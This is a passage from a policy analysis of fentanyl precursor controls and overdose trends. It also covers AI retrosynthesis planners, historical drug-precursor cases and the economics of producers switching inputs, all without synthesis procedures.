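Both series also have strong trends, and any two series that rise and then fall will look related. Dasgupta and colleagues show this with consumer price inflation, which has no pharmacological link to overdoses. Its correlation with overdose deaths was 0.63, well above the 0.37 that Vangelov's team had reported for purity. To remove shared trends, the critics compared monthly changes instead of levels. In simplified form, their model is

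D(t) = g · P(t) + e(t)

P(t) is the part of a month's change in purity that earlier months did not predict. D(t) is the death rate after the same filtering, and e(t) is everything else that affects deaths. The gain, g, is the number of extra monthly deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point of purity. In the period of rising purity, g was close to zero in the Northeast, Midwest and South. In the period of falling purity, it was positive in all four regions but statistically significant only in the Northeast and Midwest.

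This shows that the original correlation is poor evidence, but each period lasts only 12 to 15 months, which is too short to rule out an effect of purity. In the Midwest, the 95% confidence interval for g while purity was rising runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.08. That range includes both zero and the estimate of 0.072 from British Columbia, where researchers had much better local data on the strength of street drugs.

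The critics' own estimates also give purity a sizeable role in the fall in deaths. Purity fell by 13.5 points in the second period, and multiplying this by each region's g gives about 19% of the fall in deaths in the South and 36% to 38% elsewhere. This calculation assumes that the estimates measure purity's effect on deaths, whereas the critics think the association probably reflects shared trends. But matching one national purity figure to regional deaths tends to make g too small, so the true share could be higher.

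The critics' more damaging objection concerns the source of the purity figures. In 2023 DEA told its laboratories to concentrate on seizures of more than 800 g, which are usually purer than what users buy. If that raised the 2023 average, part of the later fall in purity never happened. But the same flaw weakens the critics' main test, because the earlier rise in purity may also have come partly from the change in sampling. In that case, there was no reason to expect deaths to rise with it.

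Measurements from patients don't depend on which samples police collect. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* found that fentanyl levels in people entering treatment in Chicago fell between 2023 and 2025, while morphine levels held steady. If patients had simply been using fewer opioids, both levels would probably have fallen. This is fairly good evidence that fentanyl had become weaker or scarcer, at least in Chicago.

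Another critique, Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, questions the word "supply" because lower purity doesn't mean dealers sold fewer pills or bags. That is true, but if they sold the same number at half the strength, they sold half as much fentanyl, and a precursor shortage would limit the amount of fentanyl.

### Other explanations

Death rates began falling in many states before any shortage. By Dasgupta's count, 45 states reached their peak before mid-2023, 25 of them in 2020 or 2021. In Toronto, opioid deaths peaked in late 2020 or early 2021, while fentanyl purity stayed high until early 2024. Something else must have caused these early declines, and it may have kept reducing deaths after 2023.

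Treatment and naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, became much more widely available. Both almost certainly saved lives, but the CDC, the US public health agency, has not estimated how much each factor contributed (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*). Naloxone alone should make fewer overdoses fatal without changing how many occur. In Canada, ambulance calls and hospital stays for opioid poisoning fell along with deaths, which suggests that overdoses also became less common. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people revived at home may never call an ambulance.

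Fewer people may also have been at risk. According to *Why have overdose deaths decreased?*, the number of Americans with opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, and doctors prescribed fewer opioids in the following years. Fentanyl had also killed many of the heaviest users, while others learned to take smaller amounts or to smoke instead of injecting. A model published in 2022 correctly predicted that opioid deaths would peak in 2023 and then decline, which is some evidence for this explanation. But the number of people with the disorder fell mostly while deaths were still high or rising, and a gradual change would not normally cut deaths by 44% to 49% in every region within a year.

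The end of the pandemic is another possible cause, since homicides and road deaths fell as well. In *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article reposted on the site QOSHE, members of Vangelov's team counter that the decline began well after the lockdowns ended and continued for two years.

Mexican traffickers may have cut production themselves. In 2023, while the US government was pursuing its leaders, a faction of the Sinaloa cartel publicly ordered producers in its territory to stop making fentanyl. If laboratories obeyed, American supply would have fallen at about the time deaths began to fall. The order can't explain the decline in Canada, because the cartel did not control Canadian laboratories, but it could help explain why deaths fell faster in the United States.

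Vangelov's team does not appear to have published a formal reply to the September 2026 critique. According to the University of Maryland, team member Jonathan Caulkins had already stressed how closely the two countries' epidemics moved together despite very different drug policies. This remains the hardest fact for the rival theories to explain, especially those that depend on American policy.

The most likely explanation is that deaths had begun to fall in much of the country for several reasons, and that weaker fentanyl made the fall much steeper from late 2023. It is less certain that a precursor shortage weakened the drug, and less certain still that Beijing caused the shortage. In her testimony, Liu similarly called the supply shock plausible but not settled.

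### Analogues, nitazenes and other replacements

Producers who can't get enough precursor for fentanyl can make a different opioid. Fentanyl analogues, which are close chemical relatives of the drug, have overtaken fentanyl in Health Canada's samples.

| Identifications in Canada | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl | 16,325 | 15,259 | 13,355 | 10,232 |
| Fentanyl analogues | 1,040 | 1,848 | 6,493 | 10,659 |

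The analogue count more than tripled in 2023, so this switch began before China's 2024 listings, as did the fall in deaths. The switch fits a shortage of fentanyl's usual precursors. But the two rows together rose from about 17,100 in 2022 to 20,900 in 2024, which doesn't look like a general shortage of opioids. Some samples contain both drugs and are counted twice, so the true total may not have risen.

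Nitazenes are synthetic opioids from a different chemical family than fentanyl, so listing fentanyl precursors does little to stop their production. Canadian authorities found a laboratory pressing nitazenes into tablets in 2024. China has since controlled nitazenes as a class, and on 1 October 2026 it did the same for the orphines, another family of opioids. China now lists whole families of finished drugs as well as individual precursors, and Europe has begun to list designer precursors by family.

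The US DEA has warned of fentanyl mixed with nitazenes, cychlorphine (an orphine), and the animal sedatives xylazine and medetomidine. Reversing an overdose from some of these mixtures takes several doses of naloxone, and naloxone does not reverse the effects of the sedatives, according to Beecher Local's *DEA warns fentanyl mixtures overwhelming overdose reversal drug* (2026). Dealers may add such drugs to make up for weak fentanyl. If so, the added drugs bring back some of the danger that a fentanyl shortage removes.

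So far, the replacements have not offset the fall in deaths. The official category of synthetic opioid deaths includes fentanyl analogues and some other synthetic opioids, so switching from one of these drugs to another would not by itself have lowered the figure.

Some critics expect the gains to be temporary or to bring new harms. Filter notes that deaths dipped in 2018, after China restricted the very potent analogue carfentanil, and rose again in 2019. INPUD's *Beyond the "fentanyl drought"*, a response from an international network of people who use drugs, disputes that cutting availability makes drug markets safer and calls for legal, regulated supply instead. Peter Reuter, who also co-wrote the Science paper, replied to Filter that a fair analysis of Australia's 2000 heroin shortage would show substantial benefits, although methamphetamine use rose immediately afterwards.

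### Purity and deaths in 2026

The decline in deaths has continued but slowed. Dasgupta estimates total US overdose deaths at 66,937 in the year to April 2026, about 40% below the peak of 112,418 in the year to August 2023. By Jennings' count, deaths fell by about 9,500 in the year to March 2026. Among the counties where he could measure a change, deaths fell in 842 and rose in 430.

Fentanyl pills have become much weaker. Beecher Local reports that the share containing a potentially lethal dose fell from 76% in the 2023 fiscal year to 29% in 2025. The DEA credits its own enforcement, but a precursor shortage would have the same effect.

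The newest figures come from *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026), a CDC study that tracked fentanyl in the urine of people in treatment for drug problems. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, concentrations fell by 38% in the Northeast, 34% in the Midwest and 65% in the South. In the West, they fell by 59% up to the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268% over the next two years, to about 50% above their early 2023 level.

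The West's market also switched from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger. Among deaths involving illicit fentanyl in the West, the share with evidence of powder rose by 74% between early 2023 and late 2025, while the share with evidence of pills fell by 72%. Several western states have had more overdose deaths since late 2024. Arizona, where deaths remain high, switched to powder comparatively late.

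If a precursor shortage weakened fentanyl across the country, producers supplying the West had evidently overcome it by 2026. Potency there started to recover little more than a year after mid-2023 and passed its old level within about three years. Potency in the other three regions has not recovered after more than three years, about twice as long as the main indicators took to recover after the methamphetamine shortage of 1995. The Partnership to End Addiction notes that the Science paper does not explain why traffickers have been so slow to find new chemicals or new suppliers, for example in India.

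Producers may have found the precursors they need and be sending stronger powder to western markets first. Or precursors may have stopped being the main constraint some time ago, and deaths elsewhere may remain low because fewer people use fentanyl and those who do take less of it. If fentanyl concentrations in the other regions rise over the next year or two as they did in the West, the shortage was probably real and is ending. If they stay low while precursors are plentiful, demand has probably fallen.

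## Route-planning software and the cost of finding another route, 1969 to 2026

A producer who loses a precursor has to find another input and then get it to work. Software can now do much of the searching. Chemists have been developing it since the 1960s to plan how to make medicines and other legal products, and language models have recently made it much more capable. In most of the cases since 1980, producers already knew of an alternative but lacked the input or the skill to use it. Easier searching would therefore weaken precursor controls less than if the main obstacle had been not knowing another route.

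### Working backwards from a medicine

Retrosynthesis means planning how to make a molecule by working backward from the finished product. The chemist asks which simpler molecules could give the product in one step, repeats the question for each of those, and stops at molecules that are already available. Aspirin takes only one step, which attaches a small group of atoms to a simpler acid that suppliers sell for acne creams and other uses. A complicated medicine may take 15 steps with many options at each, so the possible routes form a large branching tree.

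In the 1950s leading chemists considered this kind of planning a creative gift that nobody could really teach. The Harvard chemist E. J. Corey disagreed, and in 1969 he and Todd Wipke published a program based on a general method. *A Way of Thinking Backwards* (Hepler-Smith, 2018) describes how the chemist drew the target on an electronic tablet and picked a strategy. The program then listed the possible ways to go back one step, and the chemist chose which to pursue. These choices kept the tree of possible routes to a manageable size.

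The program was never widely used, partly because computers were too weak and partly because chemists enjoyed planning routes and thought they did it better. But the method became a standard part of chemists' training, so organic chemists have known for decades how to look for another route without a computer.

### From hand-written rules to language models

Later programs needed less help from the user but a lot of preparation. The developers of one, Chematica, entered 50,000 chemical rules by hand. Chematica planned workable routes to eight compounds that chemists had thought hard to make, according to Chemistry World's *AI-invented syntheses are a hit in their lab debut*. Chematica's lead developer believed this was the first time a computer-planned synthesis had worked in a laboratory.

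Segler, Preuss and Waller (2017), in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses*, automatically extracted about 300,000 rules from 12.4 million published reactions. Some 46,000 of these rules applied to a typical molecule, so a six-step route would have about 46,000⁶, or roughly 10²⁸, possible sequences, far too many to check.

Their planner narrows the search with neural networks. For each molecule, one network, trained on past syntheses, selects at most 50 rules that chemists tend to use on similar molecules. Another discards reactions that probably won't work. The planner then runs quick trial continuations of the remaining options to check which ones reach available inputs, and searches the promising branches more. The Go program AlphaGo used the same technique, Monte Carlo tree search, to choose its moves.

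To test the planner, Segler and colleagues trained it only on reactions published before 2015 and gave it 497 molecules first reported later. It found routes for 92% of them within a minute each, while an older search method with a hand-designed scoring rule found routes for 4%. *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI*, the version published in *Nature* in 2018, reports that chemists in a double-blind comparison rated the planner's routes, on average, as equal to published ones.

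A planner of this kind can only combine stored rules, whereas language models can write new steps. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*, Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a system of several language-model agents for molecules found in living things, which are often too intricate for the older planners. One agent proposes strategies, another turns each strategy into a full route, a critic looks for steps that wouldn't work, and an editor repairs them.

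The team released routes to 1,098 natural products. In a blinded review, expert chemists judged the most important steps about as good as those in published human work. For one molecule, the system proposed much the same strategy as a synthesis published after its language model's training had ended, so it could not have copied that synthesis. Nobody ran the routes in a laboratory.

These abilities no longer require a very large model. *Solvent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a small fraction of what the largest models have. It drafts a route, checks the inputs against a catalogue, and revises the route if something is unavailable. Averaged over four benchmarks, it succeeded on 62% of targets, close to the 64% of OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.5, which took only a sample of the same tests. The model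 it was built on, which already had some training in retrosynthesis, scored 0.2%. Solvent scored only 19% when it had the fewest rounds, which suggests that the chance to revise mattered a great deal.

### How a planner ranks its routes

A planner often finds several routes and has to rank them. *RetroPlanner* (2026) uses three measures: how many steps pass a plausibility filter, how many steps a second model confirms by predicting the reaction forwards, and how much the inputs cost. One route beats another only if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

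Suppose two six-step routes do equally well in the forward check (the numbers here are invented). The first passes the plausibility filter on all six steps, and its inputs cost $30. The second passes on five, and its inputs cost $10. Neither is better on both measures, so the planner returns both. A chemist still has to decide whether the saving is worth the doubtful step.

### What "solved" means in a benchmark

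Many tests count a molecule as solved if every branch of the proposed route ends in an available input. Morgunov and Batista (2025) show in *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* that this can be a weak measure of success. In an earlier test, planners that solved over 97% of the molecules included the known route among their first ten suggestions only 35% to 50% of the time. The table gives results from several tests with different definitions of success.

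| Test | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 497 molecules first reported after 2014 | The route ends in known building blocks | 92% |
| 190 molecules from patents | The route ends in inputs on sale | 73% for the highest-scoring planner |
| The same 190 molecules and planner | The route matches the reference route | 10% |
| Four benchmarks used for Solvent | The inputs are on sale and every step passes an automatic check | 62% for Solvent |

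Requiring a match with the reference route is too strict, because a molecule can have several good routes and a new one may be better. But Morgunov and Batista also found "solved" routes that break basic rules of chemistry, such as steps in which no reactant supplies part of the product. In one case the planner joined seven molecules in a single implausible step, reproducing an error in the benchmark's reference route. A newer planner that avoided the error scored worse as a result.

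Researchers also disagree about which inputs are available, and their longest list is more than a thousand times the length of their shortest. In one large benchmark drawn from patents, only 56% of the 13,306 starting molecules appeared on a realistic list of chemicals for sale. Segler and colleagues also used a generous list. About four fifths of the inputs they permitted qualified because chemists had often used them before, not because a supplier sold them.

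The automatic check that Wang and colleagues use is an improvement, but it can be wrong. With a larger search budget, which lets the model make many attempts at each molecule, Solvent's average rises to 93%. Extra attempts make the model more likely to find a good route, but they also make it more likely that a bad one passes the check. The older benchmarks have little room left for improvement, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, so a planner that scores 98% on them may not be more useful than one that scores 93%.

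### From a proposed route to a working one

Each uncertain step makes a route more likely to fail. If each step in a six-step route has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the whole route has a chance of 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Such chances are hard for planning software to estimate because chemists seldom publish their failures. Segler and colleagues had to generate 100 million artificial failed reactions to train their filter, which does not account for reaction conditions.

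Even a sound route does not include all the details needed to carry it out. In 2019 a team at MIT connected planning software to a robot that made 15 medicines, including aspirin. According to MIT News' *Guided by AI, robotic platform automates molecule manufacture*, chemists first had to turn each proposed route into detailed instructions, and sometimes had to run experiments to do it. One of the project's leaders said that published chemistry did not contain enough information for the robot to run the software's routes directly. Language models may since have narrowed this gap, but Wang and colleagues warned in 2026 that computer checks can't establish whether a route will work in practice, how much it will produce or whether it is safe to run.

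Producing in bulk is even harder. A catalogue entry may mean only that a supplier sells a few grams of a chemical at a time to registered laboratories, not that anyone would deliver tons of it to a buyer with no legitimate business. Mexican methamphetamine producers were buying precursors by the hundreds of tons, so a route that depended on a rare laboratory chemical would have been useless to them.

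### How much did searching ever limit illicit producers?

The P2P route was decades old when Mexican producers went back to it, so they didn't need route-planning software to find a starting point. It took them years to make the product as strong as before. After the US act of 1988, methamphetamine producers only had to notice that tablets were exempt. Cocaine producers went on using permanganate, and many Canadian fentanyl producers went on using precursors that had been illegal for years, so both groups needed suppliers more than new routes.

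These cases may understate how much knowledge matters, since producers who quit because they knew no other route leave little evidence. Some of the small American producers who stopped after states restricted cold medicines may not have known another way to make the drug. But route-planning software would not have given them the skill or bulk supplies they also lacked, or helped them compete with cheap imports. Large trafficking groups could already afford to hire chemists.

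Easier searching could matter more for designer precursors, because traffickers need a new chemical each time regulators ban the old one. But finding one was apparently not very hard even before language models could plan routes. By 2020, traffickers in Europe were moving to a replacement before the EU had listed the chemical they were using. A chemist can fairly easily think of a close relative of a known precursor, so software could not have saved traffickers much time.

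Route-planning software could save traffickers more work as governments control whole families of precursors, because the remaining alternatives would be less obvious. Traffickers would still need a willing manufacturer and a way to process the new chemical in quantity. No one could tell from the seizure data whether software had helped, because the replacement would be the same chemical whether a person or a program found it.

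### Foreseeing substitutes

Regulators have more to gain from a list of possible routes than traffickers do, because they only need to know which chemicals are worth watching, while a trafficker needs a route that works. If route-planning software proposes ten substitute chemicals and eight turn out to be useless, the regulator has wasted some effort on eight harmless listings but has also listed the other two before anyone uses them.

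Most official lists still depend heavily on what authorities have already found. When the DEA updated its surveillance list in June 2025, it drew on reports of laboratory seizures, forensic and profiling data, and intelligence, according to FDA Law Blog's *DEA Cranks Out Updated Special Surveillance List and Proposed Regulatory Actions*. Other bodies have begun to look further ahead. In 2024, INCB gave governments a list of possible substitutes for the chemicals in the treaty tables. In 2025, the EU's drugs agency carried out its first assessments of individual precursors, which led to the nine listings that took effect in September 2026 (EUDA, 2026). It is unclear whether either body used route-planning software, but such software could speed up this work.

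The possible gain from foresight is hard to estimate. In the European Commission's hypothetical scenarios, listing a designer precursor within two years of its first detection cuts illicit trade in it by 90%, and listing it within four years cuts the trade by 80%. Acting two years sooner therefore adds only ten percentage points to the reduction. But the scenarios consider one chemical at a time, and the larger benefit of foresight would come from listing a chemical's likely replacements along with it.

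A long list of predicted chemicals would also mean more screening for companies, and governments would again be listing chemicals without evidence of illicit use. The European chemical industry's association, Cefic, wants the law to keep naming individual substances, ideally with registry numbers, instead of listing families. Regulators could partly meet this objection by using a planner to pick out the family members most likely to be useful, which the law could then list by name. But some would have no registry number because nobody has ever made them. Regulators would also have to decide whether to publish their predictions, since a public list of good substitutes could help traffickers until the controls took effect.

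Prediction can also help with detection. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *A new method could spot fentanyl variants no one has cataloged yet* that researchers have used machine learning to help predict the chemical signatures of more than a billion possible fentanyls. The work covers finished drugs, but similar predictions for precursors could help customs scanners recognise chemicals that nobody has seized before.

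### Safeguards in software and laboratories

Companies that offer general AI models online usually prohibit their use for making illegal drugs or weapons and train the models to refuse such requests. These safeguards sometimes fail, and they offer little protection once people can download a model and run it themselves. Specialised route-planning software has received less attention. The ethics statement for Solvent, for example, covers human subjects, personal data and discrimination, but not misuse.

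Laboratories have another chance to catch a harmful request, because someone usually has to turn the route into a recipe. The MIT chemists reviewed every route before the robot ran it. They did this to make the chemistry work, but a reviewer who understands a route well enough to correct it can also recognise what it is for. As robots take over more of this work, laboratories will no longer need the review to get a result, so they will have to choose to keep it as a safety check.

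Checks on chemical sales don't depend on how the buyer found the route. A seller who asks what an order is for, or an official who holds up a suspicious export, can stop a plan from a language model as easily as one from a textbook. But if the software leads traffickers to chemicals that no one is watching, those checks will work only when regulators have thought of the same chemicals first.

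## What predicts how fast and how cheaply producers switch

Producers have usually recovered fastest when they could get the same chemical, or a very close relative, from somewhere the control didn't reach. The switch in Mexico set producers back the most, where the alternative was a different route that made a weaker drug for years. It is hard to conclude much more, because there are few cases and the conditions that might speed up or slow down a switch tend to occur together.

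### What the systematic reviews found

In 2011 McKetin and colleagues reviewed ten studies of methamphetamine controls, all in North America. Seven of the 15 interventions reduced supply or use, by 12% to 77%. Two of the largest reductions came after the authorities closed companies that were diverting chemicals. Most failures happened because producers had another source of precursors or dealers could import the finished drug.

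In a 2024 reassessment of the studies by James Cunningham's team, Giommoni added that the same rule can work in one place and not in another. The 1997 US rule on pseudoephedrine products cut voluntary treatment admissions by 31% in California but had no effect in Texas, where few people were in treatment and methamphetamine kept arriving from Mexico. Giommoni also noted that most of the 26 regulations were connected, since many closed gaps in earlier ones. They therefore amount to far fewer than 26 separate tests.

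In a 2025 review, Giommoni and colleagues extended the search to other drugs and countries. They found 26 studies of 37 interventions, and judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective. The effects lasted from a few months to at least seven years. The effective interventions were 5 of the 10 wholesale controls, 7 of the 25 retail controls and both supplier closures.

The count of 14 probably overstates how often controls affect a whole market. According to the review's tables, four of the 14 are American state laws that reduced laboratory seizures, and where researchers checked prices, they found no change. The review counts the 1995 shortage twice, once for the rule and once for the closures. It also counts Mexico's January 2005 decision to tighten controls separately from the import limits that followed in November. Without the state laws and these duplicates, about eight separate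 events remain. The count of 23 failures may be slightly too high, because it includes two rules on cocaine chemicals that each changed one of the three indicators.

The review gives three reasons why rules failed. Some rules covered chemicals that producers weren't using, like the 2005 US rule on acetic anhydride mixtures. Others affected only small producers. In the remaining cases, suppliers found new sources or routes. For example, arrests and hospital admissions for methamphetamine did not fall after the Czech Republic restricted sales of cold medicine in 2009. The researchers think organised groups took over the trade and bought medicine in neighbouring countries with weaker rules.

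Retail limits may work better where small laboratories supply more of the market. In Queensland, Australia, treatment admissions fell for about two and a half years after a January 2006 rule on pseudoephedrine medicines. They rose again when pharmacies had to start reporting sales in 2008, which is hard to explain. In the United States, one study linked the retail limits to a rise of about 3% in thefts, burglaries and assaults, so controls may also harm people other than producers and patients.

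Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine recovers faster than cocaine or heroin because its producers can more easily change precursors and move their laboratories. This is plausible, but their figures support it only weakly, because cocaine recovered before methamphetamine after the 1988 US act, which restricted chemicals for all three drugs.

According to the review, the effects of precursor controls on methamphetamine typically last two years at most. Yet one study in the review found that the number of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by 35% after Mexico closed a supplier in 2007, and had only partly recovered by 2014. The closure alone can hardly explain seven years of lower use, since Mexican supply was recovering by 2009. The weaker P2P methamphetamine that followed is a likelier reason.

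The evidence is also narrow. Of the 26 studies, 23 concern methamphetamine and 20 come from the United States. None covers fentanyl, and the newest intervention dates from 2010, before designer precursors became common. Seven studies carried a high risk that some other event had influenced the results. None examined in detail how strictly the authorities enforced the rules.

### The main cases compared

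The last column of the table rates the evidence that the control itself reduced supply.

| Control | First response | Switching lag | Switching cost | Did supply recover? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2P, US, 1980 | Ephedrine | 8 years at most | None visible; the drug probably became stronger | Probably | Weak |
| Ephedrine powder, US, 1989 | Tablets and foreign powder | 3 to 5 years | Purity down 17 points | Yes | Fair |
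| Acetic anhydride, US, 1989 | Unclear | 2 to 5 years | Heroin price up 93% | Yes | Weak |
| Ephedrine tablets and their suppliers, US, 1995 | Pseudoephedrine tablets and foreign powder | 4 months for price, 18 for purity | Price tripled; purity fell from 90% to 20% | Yes | Strong |
| Cold medicines, US states, 2004–06 | Imports from Mexico | No visible shortage | Domestic production costs at least doubled | It hardly fell | Strong evidence of little effect |
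| Ephedrine, Mexico, 2005–08 | Smuggled ephedrine, then P2P | 1 to 4 years for supply, 2 to 5 for P2P | Weaker drug for 6 to 12 years | Yes | Fairly strong |
| Sodium permanganate, US, 2006 | Probably diverted potassium permanganate | 8 or 9 years, if the rule caused the shortage | Cocaine price up 24% to 100% | Yes | Disputed |
| Fertiliser, Afghanistan, 2010 | Smuggling from Pakistan | Months; 3 years for the second chemical | No lasting cost visible | It never clearly fell | Weak |
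| Designer precursors, EU, 2013–22 | A close relative of the listed chemical | About 5 years, later 2 | Some extra processing | Probably | Fair for precursors, unknown for drugs |
| Fentanyl precursors, 2022–25 | Unlisted precursors and other opioids | About 3 years in the western US, longer elsewhere | Weaker fentanyl | Only in the West | Disputed |

The evidence tends to be weakest for the longest lags. In the two shortages with the best evidence, those of 1995 and of Mexico after 2005, supply recovered within about four years. The permanganate and fentanyl shortages lasted longer, but it is unclear how much precursor controls contributed to either.

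### How an input's price affects the cost of the product

Economists have a standard formula for how much less of an input producers buy when it becomes more expensive. They developed it for labour, but it applies equally to a chemical. If the price of the input rises by 1%, the quantity that producers buy falls by about

sη + (1 − s)σ percent

Here s is the input's share of production costs. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which sales of the product fall when its price rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace the input when its relative price changes. A σ of 0 means they can't replace it at all, and a very high σ means another input works almost as well.

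*The Demand for Labor in the Long Run* (Hamermesh, 1984) gives a proof that starts from the cost of making one unit, c, which depends on the input's price, w. Competition keeps the product's price equal to c, so the industry sells D(c) units. The amount of the input used in each unit equals the rate at which c rises with w, written c′(w). Total demand for the input is therefore D(c) × c′(w), and a higher w reduces both factors. Sales fall because the product costs more, which gives the term sη. Each unit also uses less of the input because producers replace some of it, which gives the term (1 − s)σ.

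The proof assumes that doubling every input doubles output and that no producer is large enough to influence prices. It also assumes that producers can buy as much of the other inputs as they want without raising those inputs' prices, and that everyone has had time to adjust. Illegal markets don't fully meet these conditions. If the replacement input is scarce too, for instance, producers will switch less than the formula predicts.

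Suppose an input makes up 30% of costs and η is 0.5 (both numbers are invented). A 1% price rise then cuts demand for the input by 0.15% if σ is 0, by 0.85% if σ is 1 and by 1.55% if σ is 2. Angrist (2024) points out in *Labor Demand*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that a larger cost share makes demand for the input more sensitive to its price only if η is greater than σ. When producers can replace the input more easily than users can give up the drug, a larger cost share makes demand for the input less sensitive.

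For drug policy, the effect on the cost of the product matters more. If σ stays the same at every price, and the input's price becomes p times what it was, the cost of the product is multiplied by

[s × p^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes p^s. If σ is 2 and an input that makes up 30% of costs becomes ten times as expensive, the bracket is 0.3/10 + 0.7 = 0.73, and the cost is multiplied by 1/0.73, or 1.37. A total ban works like an infinite price, so it multiplies the cost by 1/0.7, or 1.43.

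| σ | 30% share, price rises tenfold | 30% share, total ban | 1% share, price rises tenfold | 1% share, total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | Production stops | 1.09 | Production stops |
| 1 | 2.0 | Production stops | 1.02 | Production stops |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

If producers can replace an input fairly easily, even a perfectly enforced ban raises their costs by less than half. If they can't, completely removing even a minor input stops production, but making it ten times as expensive adds at most 9% to their costs, so they will pay. A control on a minor but essential chemical therefore has to keep it away from producers, because extra paperwork, bribes and smuggling costs would hardly matter to them.

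The first formula is reliable only for small price changes. Chirinko and Mallick (2011) showed that its original derivation wrongly treated the input's share of costs as constant. In the example, where that share starts at 30%, a tenfold price rise increases it to 81% if σ is 0 and reduces it to 4% if σ is 2. The table uses the second formula because it accounts for these changes.

Nobody seems to have estimated σ for a precursor, but American state laws on cold medicine allow a rough estimate for a related choice, between domestic and imported methamphetamine. *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets* (Freylejer and Orr, 2023) estimates how much the laws raised domestic costs and imports. If we treat domestic and imported methamphetamine as inputs in the second formula, the paper's figures for areas near the border imply a σ of about 2.

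According to Giommoni and colleagues, Freylejer and Orr's model implies that prices rose by 30% to 35% near the border and by 40% to 55% farthest from it. Without imports, prices would have more than doubled. Dobkin and colleagues found no change in actual prices, so switching to imports may have been easier than a σ of 2 implies. The laws reduced laboratory seizures most in the middle of the country. Freylejer and Orr take this as a sign that some regions could switch to imports more easily than others.

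Even a large rise in production costs can be hard to detect in retail prices. In *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission*, Caulkins (2025) analysed recent police reports of drug prices. Methamphetamine cost $5.53 a gram when bought by the kilogram and $45.75 when bought as a single gram, so production and smuggling account for at most about 12% of the retail price. If a precursor made up 30% of the kilogram price, and dealers added the same number of dollars as before, a tenfold rise in the precursor's price would add about $15 to a retail gram with σ at 0. With σ at 2 it would add about $2, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price variation.

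### Why sudden shortages have larger effects

In 1995 the price of methamphetamine tripled. According to the formulas, a rise in the price of an input could hardly have tripled the retail price, but they describe a market that has had time to adjust. In the first weeks after a supplier closes, producers have not yet found another one, so σ is close to 0, whatever it may be later. Producers also can't get the chemical during those weeks, even at a higher price.

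The price then depends on how much users will pay for what is left. If η is 0.5 at every price, halving the supply quadruples the price, and a tripled price implies that sales have fallen by about 42%. The input's share of costs doesn't affect this calculation, so losing a chemical that makes up 1% of costs can cause as large a shortage as losing one that makes up 30%. As producers find other supplies, the price falls back towards the cost of the next-best option, a process that took four months in 1995.

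Users also adjust, by taking less or switching drugs. Midgette and Reuter (2024) suggest that American cocaine use may have declined because methamphetamine became cheaper. If users can switch drugs, η is higher, and a shortage raises the price less.

The size of the initial shortage therefore depends on how much of the supply a control removes before producers can react, while the lasting cost of switching depends on how good the alternative is.

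### Testing the predictors against the cases

The cost gap between the restricted input and the next-best option predicts the lasting burden well. Producers who could get the same chemical elsewhere, or a close relative of it, seem to have faced no large lasting burden, whereas Mexican producers made a weaker drug for at least six years. This is nearly true by definition, because the cost of switching is largely that gap. As with choice structuring properties, the comparison is a prediction only if someone makes it in advance.

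The cost gap is a poorer guide to the switching lag. Tablets were a close substitute for ephedrine powder after the 1988 act, but the market took years to recover. Potassium permanganate was an almost perfect substitute for sodium permanganate, yet the cocaine shortage was the longest of all. Such a long shortage is surprising for a chemical so easy to replace, which is another reason to doubt that the 2006 rule caused most of it. However, the existing control on potassium permanganate may have been working unusually well.

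Producers already knew another route in nearly every case, so it is almost impossible to test whether knowing one makes them switch faster. The exceptions are designer precursors and some fentanyl precursors, for which producers needed a new chemical each time. These producers switched fairly quickly, especially in recent years, so not knowing the next chemical doesn't seem to have delayed them for long. Mexican producers took longer to learn to use a known route well.

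Large, skilled producers appear to cope better than small ones. Many small American laboratories closed after the retail limits, and in the Czech Republic organised groups seem to have replaced smaller producers. In Canada, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions rose by about 20% after each of two rules in 2003 and 2004. Researchers suggested that sophisticated groups had replaced small producers there too and were making a better product. Giommoni doubts this, because other research indicates that the number of sellers, importers and exporters in Canada grew between 1999 and 2009.

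It is hard to tell how much a producer's size helps and how much its location does. When American states restricted cold medicine, Mexican producers were larger and more skilled than their American competitors, but they could also still import pseudoephedrine in bulk. A small producer with the same access might have done just as well.

There is hardly any direct evidence on stockpiles. If producers build up reserves when they expect a control, a surprise control should do more damage than an announced one. The surprise closures of suppliers in 1995 and 2007 both had very large effects. Mexico's 2008 ban, which the government had announced the year before, cut Mexican treatment admissions by only a further 15% and had no clear effect in the United States. This pattern fits stockpiling, but it could also have arisen because the closed companies had supplied a large part of the market, or because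 the import limits had left less legal ephedrine for the 2008 ban to remove.

Controlling substitutes at the same time probably helps, but only if authorities enforce the extra controls. The 1988 act also covered phenylacetic acid, and American producers did not go back to P2P on a large scale in the 1990s. But seizures of designer precursors dropped only briefly after the EU listed several of them together in 2020. In Afghanistan, insurgents switched to a chemical whose import was already illegal, and many Canadian fentanyl producers never stopped using listed precursors. The recent listings of whole chemical families could be a better test, but they are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on drug supply.

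Enforcement may matter more than any of these factors, but the reviews can't show whether it does, because the studies record when a rule took effect and not how officials enforced it. Both supplier closures in the 2025 review worked, which suggests that acting against particular companies is more effective than a general rule. But there were only two, and researchers may have studied them because the effects were so striking.

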